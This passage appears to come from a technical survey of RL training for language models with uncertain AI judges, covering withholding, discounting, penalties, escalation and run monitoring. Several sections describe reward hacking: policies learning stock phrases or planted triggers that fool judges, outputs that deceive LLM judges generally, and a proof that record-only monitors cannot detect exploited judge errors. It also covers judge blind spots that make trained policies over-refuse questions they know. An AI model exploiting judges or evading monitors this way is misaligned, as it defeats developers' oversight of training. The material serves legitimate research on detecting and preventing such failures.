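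Gupta and Joshi report that only 25% to 39% of the responses their verifier approved were right, and that using it as a hard filter made training worse. An invented example shows how such a verifier can still help when its approvals add weight to a vote. Out of 64 responses, 20 give the same wrong answer, 14 give the right one and 30 each give a different wrong answer. The verifier approves 2 of the first group, 5 of the second and 8 of the third, so only a third of its approvals are correct. If each approved response gets five votes and every other response gets one, the right answer still wins by 34 to 28, because most of the mistaken approvals are spread over different answers.

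Now suppose an easier question gets 40 right responses and 10 that share a wrong answer, and the verifier approves only 2 of the right ones and 3 of the wrong ones. The wrong answer wins by 3 to 2 under a hard filter, which counts only approved responses. With soft weights, the right answer wins by 48 to 22 because the responses the verifier didn't approve still count.

The weights here affect the vote that chooses the answer. Every response that matches that answer then gets the full reward, whether or not it was verified. The result is therefore more direct evidence for weighting weak signals when combining them than for shrinking rewards. RaRE's confidence weights, described earlier, also apply at this stage, when the method combines two judges' ratings.

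An older form of discounting addressed overconfidence in the judge. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers had a language model write out its reasoning before choosing between two responses, which often left its probabilities close to 0 or 1. They clamped these probabilities to between 40% and 60% before training a reward model on them. Under the log-odds formula used earlier for divided votes, a 99% label corresponds to a score gap of 4.6, and a 60% label to a gap of only 0.41. Clamping therefore weakens the most confident verdicts and leaves a 50% verdict unchanged, whereas withholding removes the least confident ones.

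### Lowering the reward under uncertainty

A penalty deliberately makes doubtful responses less attractive. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one from an imagined opponent. The reward model gives a probability distribution over the true reward, and the opponent may replace it with a worse one, but pays a cost for moving far from the original. The worst case that the opponent can produce is

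$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

If the distribution is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this simplifies to

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

Several older rules for combining an ensemble of reward models are special cases of the formula. When $\beta$ is very large, the opponent can change almost nothing and the result is the average score. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score any member gives. For values in between, the simplified version matches a common rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average.

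Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\beta$ to the coefficient already used to penalise the policy for drifting from its reference model, though they note that the two could differ. The table shows both formulas applied to the running example, in which the reward is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise.

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Simplified formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
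| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | −15.20 |

The last value of $\beta$ is the drift coefficient from an experiment described below. At this value, the simplified formula gives a reward far below any score the judge could give, and even the exact formula scores a response that is probably right as if it were almost certainly wrong. A developer who uses a small drift coefficient would therefore need a separate, larger $\beta$ for the uncertainty penalty.

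The variance is also hard to measure. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five ensemble members its relative error is about 71%, so a penalty that should be 0.4 could easily come out at 0.1 or 0.7. Their paper is purely theoretical, but they cite experiments by Coste and colleagues in which penalties of this kind reduced reward hacking, and work by Eisenstein and colleagues showing that ensemble members can share blind spots.

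Neutrality and pessimism differ most when the policy has learned a trick. Suppose that a stock phrase raises a response's score from 0.5 to 0.8 and also makes the judge unsure. Withholding the reward stops training from reinforcing the phrase, but doesn't discourage a policy that already uses it. With $\beta = 0.2$, the penalised reward is 0.4, which is 0.1 lower than the score without the phrase, so the phrase should become rarer. The arithmetic experiments with planted keywords suggested that policies drop a trigger when training penalises some of the wrong answers that contain it.

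A good response in an unusual style receives the same penalty. Suppose two responses each have an estimated reward of 0.8, but the judge's standard deviation is 0.1 for the familiar style and 0.4 for the unfamiliar one. Their penalised rewards are 0.78 and 0.40. Training then favours the familiar style, although the judge rates both responses equally, and the policy produces fewer examples that could show the unfamiliar style is good. The penalty also makes uncertain rejections harsher, since an estimated reward of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4 falls to −0.2.

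In GRPO, only differences in uncertainty within a group have this effect. If the judge is equally unsure about all the responses to a prompt, the penalty lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group mean cancels it.

### Escalating to a stronger judge

Escalation replaces a doubtful verdict with one from a stronger judge, which takes more compute. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu and colleagues combine a fast reward model that compares two responses with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before it answers. They trained the fast model on about 6,800 human comparisons. For each new pair of responses, it outputs a preference and an uncertainty $u$, which starts at 1 and rises as the pair becomes less like the training data. If $u$ exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 decides instead.

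The rule deliberately ignores doubt that arises because two responses are about equally good. A stronger judge has little to add in those cases, so a near-even preference alone does not trigger a call. DeepSeek-R1, the stronger judge, can also return a tie, so its verdict may still be neutral.

Xu and colleagues compared this rule with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs with known preferences.

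| Share of pairs sent | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

The uncertain pairs took DeepSeek-R1 longer to judge, so routing 24.1% of pairs by uncertainty took 540 seconds, about as long as routing 42.5% at random. For that same time, routing by uncertainty was still more accurate, at 90.6% compared with 89.1%. On RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, routing 44.1% of pairs by uncertainty raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for random routing and 88.1% for sending every pair.

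The effect on trained policies was smaller. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 24.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, before training and 28.1% after training with the fast model alone. Sending the stronger judge 18.3% of pairs, chosen by uncertainty, raised this to 29.8%, and sending it 17.5% at random gave 28.5%. But sending 6.4% at random gave 26.5%, which is 1.6 points worse than the fast model alone. Either scores vary by a point or two between training runs, or the two judges' rewards do not combine well. The 1.7-point gain from routing by uncertainty is about the same size as this unexplained drop.

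The experiment also lacks the most relevant comparison here, a run that sets the reward difference of every uncertain pair to zero without calling DeepSeek-R1. That run would show how much of the gain came from DeepSeek-R1's better verdicts and how much from removing the bad ones.

The second opinion can come from a person. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) trains simulated robot arms on a vision-language model's comparisons of recorded behaviour, and sorts those comparisons by how strongly they conflict with the reward model learned so far. It keeps the label if the conflict is below a lower threshold, and flips it if the conflict is above an upper threshold, on the assumption that the label is wrong. People relabel a random sample of the comparisons in between, as many as the budget allows, and the method leaves the rest out of training.

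The method matched or beat earlier ones on five manipulation tasks with up to half as many human labels. The human answers also help fine-tune the vision-language model, so each one can improve its later verdicts. Flipping labels is the riskiest step. If the reward model has already learned a consistent bias from the judge, a label that corrects the bias will conflict strongly with the reward model, and the method will flip the correct label.

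A policy can sometimes act as its own second judge. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, found that having a model check candidate answers beat its own majority vote by up to about 5 points when few responses agreed, but gained nothing when most agreed. Their method therefore escalates only when agreement is low, using checking to choose the answer, and withholds the update if no candidate passes.

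The choice of which problems to label also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which correct labels for 20% of problems prevented a training collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose at random. Their survey also describes TinyV, which uses a small model to recheck only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer.

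### JURY-RL: votes, proofs and a fallback reward

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, escalate to a proof checker and also have to decide what to do when it gives no answer. Their method trains a policy on mathematics problems without an answer key:

1. The policy answers each problem eight times.
2. The most common answer becomes the candidate.
3. Other models translate the problem and the candidate into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and try to prove the candidate correct.
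4. If the proof succeeds, responses with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.
5. If it fails, all eight responses get a fallback reward called ResZero.

Checking only one candidate per problem limits the computation needed. The checker still makes mistakes, because translating a problem into Lean can change its meaning. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers it approved were right, compared with 75.9% for a language-model judge, but it approved only 88.0% of right answers, compared with 96.1% for the judge.

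A failed proof doesn't show that an answer is wrong, so step 5 handles an uncertain verdict. Giving all eight responses a reward of 0 would make every advantage zero, which has the same effect as withholding the whole group's rewards. Chen and colleagues compared ResZero with this fallback and two others. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks in mathematics, code and general knowledge.

| Reward when the proof fails | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
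|---|---|---|---|
| ResZero | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| 0 for every response | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| 1 for a randomly chosen answer | 30.14 | 27.80 | 37.03 |
| 1 for the most common answer | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| *Majority vote, no proof checker* | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| *Known correct answers* | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

ResZero performed as well as training on the correct answers and beat withholding rewards (setting them to zero) by an average of 1.3 points. For the smallest model, most of the gain came from harder mathematics. That model scored 66.4 on MATH-500 with ResZero and 59.9 with zero rewards, but zero rewards did slightly better on grade-school problems.

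However, the table also gives a reason to distrust small differences. Rewarding the most common answer whether or not the proof succeeds is the same rule as majority voting without a proof checker, so those two rows should match. They differ by 4.4 points for one Qwen model and 7.3 for the other. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to faster collapse onto wrong answers, but identical rewards cannot explain why one method would collapse faster. Either the two implementations differ in some other way, or results vary by several points between training runs. If they vary that much, a 1.3-point lead over withholding could be luck.

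ResZero has an average of zero in every group, but it isn't neutral towards individual responses. Let $\alpha$ be the share of responses that gave the most common answer. For a response $i$ with a different answer, let $z_i$ be the share of the other dissenting responses that agree with it, and let $\bar z$ be the average of these values. With $c = 0.01$, the rewards are

$$r_i = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(z_i-\bar z) + c\,\alpha^2 & \text{if response } i \text{ dissents}\\[2pt] -c\,\alpha + c\,\alpha^2 & \text{if it gave the most common answer}\end{cases}$$

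Suppose four responses answer A, three answer B and one answers C, and the attempt to prove A fails.

| Answer | ResZero reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A (four responses) | −0.0025 | −0.02 |
| B (three responses) | +0.0858 | +0.84 |
| C (one response) | −0.2475 | −2.42 |

The update barely changes A, reinforces the runner-up, B, and strongly discourages the lone answer, C, although nothing has shown whether B or C is right. If six responses answer A and the other two disagree with both A and each other, each A gets an advantage of −0.58 and each dissenter gets +1.73. The rewards differ by less than 0.01, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so this small difference still produces a full-sized update towards the minority answers.

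ResZero can help a policy that has settled on a wrong answer. It keeps the policy producing several different answers, which fits the finding that JURY-RL did best when the policy had many attempts. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B trained with JURY-RL solved 59.4% of problems at least once in 4 to 16 attempts, compared with 55.4% when trained on correct answers. But the checker also fails to approve 12% of right answers, and for those ResZero moves the policy away from the right answer. Such a fallback makes sense only if an unproved majority answer is usually wrong. Otherwise, giving the whole group zero reward is safer.

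### Matching the option to the errors and the budget

When errors are random, we can compare the options directly using the earlier measure of progress per update. The example there used a made-up judge that is 95% accurate on 60% of cases and less accurate on the rest. The best discount weights each verdict by its average signal, which is 0.9 for the strong cases and, for example, 0.1 for weak cases where the judge is 55% accurate. Escalation here means sending all the weak cases to a judge that is 90% accurate.

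| Accuracy on the weak cases | Always-on feedback | Withhold | Discount | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 75% | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

A well-chosen discount never does worse on this measure than withholding or always-on feedback, since these are just discounts with weights of 0 and 1 respectively. But discounting needs reliable weights, which have to come from a labelled sample. When the weak verdicts are close to chance, withholding does just as well and needs only a threshold.

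Escalation makes the most progress per update, so whether to use it depends on its cost. When the weak verdicts are 55% accurate, escalation multiplies progress by about 1.5 and requires a second opinion on 40% of cases. This is worthwhile if a call to the stronger judge costs less than about 1.3 times the cost of generating and judging a rollout. If the weak verdicts are 75% accurate, that limit falls to about 0.65 times. The stronger judge also has to be accurate enough. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

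The cause of the judge's uncertainty can rule out some options. When two responses are about equally good, a stronger judge would probably call a tie, so a developer can withhold the verdict without consulting one. When the response is unfamiliar, only escalation can show whether it is good. If the developer can't afford a stronger judge, withholding avoids training the policy for or against such responses, while a penalty would train it to stop producing them. Discounting is a poor choice where the weaker judge's verdicts are wrong more often than right, because giving them even a small weight pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

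Penalties are most useful when the labelled sample shows that the judge becomes unsure about a trick the policy can learn. They make sense especially if a successful exploit would do much more damage than losing a good idea, and the policy already has enough familiar ways to succeed. A developer can limit the side effects by penalising only doubtful acceptances, withholding the reward for doubtful rejections, and then recomputing the group's advantages.

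None of these options helps when the judge is wrong with full confidence. Also sending some confident verdicts to a stronger judge would catch some of these errors, but a policy that has learned to exploit the judge may need very frequent correction. Gupta and Joshi report that in the experiments with planted errors, using a perfect judge in place of the flawed one on every tenth step meant that learning was delayed where it had previously plateaued. Preventing a collapse required a perfect judge on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

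## Checking a training run that withholds rewards

A run that withholds rewards can go wrong while its reward curve keeps rising. The judge may be confidently wrong about one kind of prompt, or the policy may drift towards responses that the judge cannot assess. The judge's accuracy can also change as the policy improves. Developers can look for signs of each problem in the logs, but they need labels that don't come from the judge to detect these problems reliably.

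### Confident errors and inherited blind spots

Withholding removes only uncertain verdicts, so the judge's confident errors still reach the policy. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied how far such errors spread beyond the training questions. In 814 runs, they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". Answers the judge accepted earned a reward of 1, rejected answers earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. Each run used 750 training questions and about 750 different test questions.

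The judge's errors about individual answers hardly carried over to new questions. One artificial judge accepted 35% of wrong answers in no particular pattern. After a policy was trained with this judge, the judge accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of its wrong answers to new questions, the rate expected by chance. Correct verdicts did not carry over much either. Policies trained with the answer key were no better at choosing which new questions to answer than an untrained model that sampled 32 answers and abstained where they disagreed.

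Errors about a whole kind of question did spread. At the usual threshold, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted so many wrong answers that policies learned to answer everything, so Yue and Vance also tested stricter thresholds. At the strictest, the judge accepted 35% of the untrained model's answers. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, although it gave the answer a 96% chance of being right. It also rejected 11 of Llama's 12 correct answers to training questions about capitals of former states. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known.

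To confirm the cause, the researchers copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. The table shows how many capitals each model then refused to give, out of those it had known and had not seen in training.

| Right answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The models could still name most of the capitals they had refused to name. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the Llama policies trained with the Qwen judge gave the right answer for 94% of these capitals.

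These judges turned mild doubt into rejection, so the experiment does not test withholding. Treating mild doubt as neutral would probably have done less damage. If training withholds the verdict on "Rome" and the other responses in the group are all "I don't know", group-mean substitution gives "Rome" the same reward as the others, 0.5, and every response has an advantage of zero. But withholding would not stop confident rejections of right answers, and comparing judges would catch few of them. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. With a majority vote of five judges, the two models still lost 85% and 95% of the capitals.

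The loss did not show up in overall accuracy or abstention rates. Per 100 new questions, policies trained with the judges refused 25.5 that they knew the answer to, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with equally strict random rejections. The judges changed only which questions the policies refused. To catch this before training, developers can collect answers that the untrained policy gives consistently, check a sample for correctness, and count how many correct answers the judge rejects for each kind of question. After training, they can count refusals for each kind of question.

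Yue and Vance also found that teaching a model when to abstain does not require the judge. They rewarded answers that matched at least 20 of the untrained model's 32 samples. If fewer than 20 samples agreed, they rewarded only "I don't know". On average, this scored within 0.2 points of training with the answer key, and the models refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about former-state capitals. Choosing the cut-off of 20 still requires a sample of labelled questions. The study covers short answers and small models, so blind spots may spread differently in essays or advice.

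### Drift towards responses the judge cannot assess

A response with zero advantage can still become more likely. Suppose a policy has three possible responses to a prompt: a clearly good one, a clearly bad one and an obscure one that the judge cannot assess. The policy is a plain softmax, which keeps a separate score for each response and converts the scores into probabilities. The good response has probability 0.1 and earns a reward of 1, while the bad one has probability 0.6 and earns 0. Training masks the obscure response and takes the probability-weighted mean reward of the other two, which is 0.1/0.7 = 0.143.

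With probabilities $p_k$ and advantages $A_k$, the gradient for each score is $g_k = p_kA_k$. A small step of size $\eta$ then changes each probability by

$$\Delta p_k = \eta\,p_k\Big(g_k - \sum_j p_j g_j\Big)$$

| Response | Probability | Advantage | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | +0.857 | +0.0129η |
| Bad | 60% | −0.143 | −0.0257η |
| Obscure | 30% | 0 | +0.0129η |

Half of the probability lost by the bad response goes to the obscure one. (Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation would change the size of the step but not this share.)

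In this model, the drift eventually reverses. With repeated small steps, the obscure response peaks at 38%, when the other two are at 31% each, and then declines as the good response takes over. On a harder prompt that starts with 1% good and 69% bad responses, the peak is 64%. A run could easily stop before the reversal. The logs would look encouraging at that stage, because in the first example the judge's approval rate among responses it can assess climbs from 14% to 50% by the peak.

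The result depends on how the policy turns parameters into probabilities. A natural-gradient step measures distance by the change in the probabilities instead of the scores. It changes each probability by $\eta\,p_kA_k$ and leaves the obscure response at 30%. Moya and colleagues note the same dependence in their own softmax example, where the more common of two equally rewarded responses becomes even more likely relative to the other. A large language model may not behave like either example.

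Direct evidence comes from responses that a checker cannot assess because they hit the length limit before giving an answer. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes three ways of handling them when training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. About 40% of responses initially hit the limit.

- With a reward of 0, the share of cut-off responses fell.
- With zero advantage and exclusion from the group mean, the share rose steadily. Accuracy on finished responses improved, but overall training accuracy declined. The report considers this a form of reward hacking.
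- With zero advantage but a 0 still counted in the mean, the result was in between.

This order fits the earlier derivation for GRPO, where leaving zeros in the mean preserves part of the push towards responses the judge can assess. On a mathematics test with four times the length limit, all three policies scored the same, and the developers chose not to mask. The cause may be specific to length, since a policy could also learn to write longer responses from its long correct answers.

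Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, saw similar growth in response length on programming problems. The more cut-off responses they masked, the faster responses lengthened and the less varied they became. Masking 30% of cut-off responses sped up this growth about as much as masking all of them. Their final method masks only a random share of the cut-off responses that do not end in repetition, and it was more stable than masking all or none. Drift towards longer responses is not always harmful, since they wanted longer outputs and masking also helped the *DAPO* system. *Cliff* (2026), which rewards individual reasoning steps, keeps the penalty on over-length responses to limit their growth.

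For an AI judge, the warning sign is falling coverage on a fixed set of prompts, especially if the judge is approving a rising share of the responses it scores. A mild penalty on withheld responses may not stop the fall. In the softmax example, the obscure response would need a reward of about −0.02, slightly below the 0 given to a clearly bad response, to keep its probability steady on the first step. Sending a random sample of withheld responses to a stronger judge is more selective than a penalty, because that judge can reward the good ones and penalise the bad ones.

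### Coverage that falls unevenly

A judge that struggles with hard problems can narrow what the policy learns. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and then each judge all the models' solutions without an answer key. The judges recognised correct answers less often on harder problems. Many worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were judging. In 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake.

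The study did not measure confidence, but a judge that struggles to solve a problem will probably also be unsure about answers to it. Suppose half of the prompts are easy and half are hard, and training uses 95% of the verdicts on the easy ones and 55% on the hard ones. Overall coverage is 75%, which looks acceptable, but hard prompts supply only 37% of the verdicts used instead of half. Their share of the updates could be even smaller, because when few verdicts in a group survive, they are often all the same and leave nothing to learn from.

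Developers can detect this by recording coverage for each topic and difficulty level. They could then lower the threshold for prompts with poor coverage, but this helps only if the extra verdicts are accurate enough. Escalating to a more capable judge may not help much either. On hard mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues found that judges' accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, levelled off at around 65% even for the most capable models, which corresponds to a $J$ of about 0.30. Answer keys and expert labels are therefore most valuable on these prompts.

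Average scores can hide the resulting losses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies trained on their own majority answers lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, while their average first-attempt success rate stayed flat or rose. In the medical experiments by Liu and colleagues, all seven policies broken down by category improved overall but got worse on emergencies. The best policy gained 10.7 points on average but lost 3.4 on emergencies. Policies trained with a single judge and no withholding also got worse on emergencies, so withholding cannot be the whole cause.

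### A judge whose accuracy changes

A threshold chosen at the start of training can become outdated because better policies make mistakes that are harder to spot. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones built consistent arguments on an early mistake.

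In an invented example of how such a change would affect the logs, the judge accepts 95% of right answers throughout, while the policy's success rate rises from 60% to 80%.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 68% | 17% |
| $J$ | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Acceptances that are right | 82% | 82% |
| Rejections that are right | 90% | 46% |

A developer who checked only accepted answers would see no change, even though the judge had lost most of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. By the end, most of its rejections would penalise right answers.

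The 68% and 17% come from two different models, not from one policy before and after training. There is less evidence from actual training runs. Gupta and Joshi cite a medical study that used a weak judge. Among newly credited rubric criteria, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a stronger judge. In another run, the policy's majority answer determined the reward. The accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

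Developers can label a fresh sample of the policy's responses at regular intervals and estimate $J$ at each level of the judge's confidence. If $J$ has fallen only among the less confident verdicts, a stricter threshold may be enough. If it has also fallen among the most confident ones, withholding cannot fix the problem, and developers need a better judge.

### Safety objections that a disagreement filter removes

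When two judges disagree, one may have detected a danger that the other missed. Liu and colleagues warn that their filter could discard these cases, and they advise separate audits for policies meant for health or science. In the four runs where GPT-4o-mini was almost always the more lenient judge, the filter withheld about a quarter of 25,600 rollouts. The stricter judge had marked down nearly all of them.

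Some of these objections were minor. One response correctly named a hormone but left out a required part of the explanation, and the judges rated it 4.00 and 2.63. But the filter treated it the same way as the response that justified overriding a child's refusal to donate bone marrow.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses contain dangerous advice. The strict judge flags 16 of them, and the lenient judge flags 4 of those 16. A disagreement filter withholds rewards for the other 12, so training penalises only 4 dangerous responses. The 4 that neither judge flags may earn a reward. If the strict judge also flags 30 harmless responses that the lenient judge passes, sending every disputed response to an expert would take 42 reviews per 1,000 responses.

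To find the problem, developers can record which judge gave the lower rating in each withheld case, and on which criterion. They can then exempt safety criteria from the filter, so that a flag from either judge leads to a review or a penalty. Penalizing responses without a review takes less work, but it would also discourage the 30 harmless responses.

### Why the training record is not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor using only the training record is guaranteed to detect judge errors that the policy has exploited. This holds even if the record includes every prompt, response, verdict, parameter and gradient, as long as the judge's verdicts are its only information about correctness.

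The proof compares two possible situations in which the judge gives the same verdicts. In one, every response the judge accepts is right, while in the other, some of them are wrong.

1. Start both runs with the same policy and the same random choices.
2. The first prompt and response are then the same, so the verdict and the update are too.
3. The updated policies are therefore identical, and the same argument applies to every later step.
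4. The two records match completely, so a monitor that reads them must raise the alarm in both cases or in neither. It either gives a false alarm in the first situation or misses the errors in the second.

A monitor that makes random choices does no better, because its chance of detecting the errors equals its chance of a false alarm. Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. For any accepted answer, swapping the right and wrong labels gives another situation with the same record, so any prediction about that answer is wrong in one of the two situations. The same swap shows that no automatic correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing the number of right answers.

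Measures of uncertainty, such as confidence scores, repeated votes and disagreement between judges, have the same problem. They depend only on the responses and the judges, so they would also be identical in both situations. They can serve as evidence about correctness only when combined with labelled examples.

The theorem assumes that the judge is fixed, gives yes-or-no verdicts and accepts every right answer. Allowing wrongful rejections adds possible situations, so it doesn't make the monitor's task any easier. However, the theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every possible situation, so particular monitors can still work on particular tasks. For example, if nearly every response turns into the same stock phrase, a person can tell that something is wrong because they know, from outside the record, what an answer should look like.

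Keeping the policy close to the reference model it started from limits how much the share of wrong but accepted responses can change. If $K$ is the average KL divergence from the reference model, this share can differ from the reference model's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 allows a change of up to 10 percentage points. A divergence of 2 allows any change, and long responses can easily exceed 2. Applying the bound also requires labels for the reference model's responses.

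### An independent check

In an experiment by Moya and colleagues, a small language model had to replace digits according to a set of rules, but the judge checked only the last two. The researchers first trained the model on a mix of right answers, wrong answers the judge would accept and answers the judge would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the judge accepted 99.4% of test responses, but only 2.2% were right.

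They then added *audits*, which are true labels for some of the accepted responses, and used them to make accepted errors less likely. When they audited every accepted response, 97.2% of test responses were right, compared with 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The labels were perfect and the error was simple, so a real task would probably need more audits for the same benefit.

A check that only measures the problem takes fewer labels. If 5% of confidently accepted responses are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. Detecting an increase takes more labels, and even with 200 at each of two checks, a rise from 5% to 10% would just miss the usual standard for statistical significance. The sample has to include confident verdicts as well as withheld ones, because the filter does not screen out confident errors.

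The labels also need to come from something the policy has not learned to fool. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), smaller judges learned from the preferences of a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and then supplied the rewards. Some policies trained this way scored well with the larger judge and on a popular benchmark by producing outputs that deceived language-model judges in general. A second language model may therefore make the same mistakes as the first. Programs that check answers exactly, experts and real outcomes are safer sources of labels.

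Developers can log the following quantities throughout a run:

- coverage on a fixed set of prompts, broken down by topic, difficulty and whether the judge accepted or rejected the response
- the false-positive rate, false-negative rate and $J$ on fresh labelled samples, separately for confident and withheld verdicts
- the training reward alongside an independent score that includes responses the judge could not assess
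- the length and variety of withheld responses, and the share of them that an independent check finds to be good
- for each disagreement, which judge gave the lower rating and whether the objection concerned safety
- the share of groups with no differences in reward
- questions the policy answered correctly before training but now gets wrong or refuses, counted by kind
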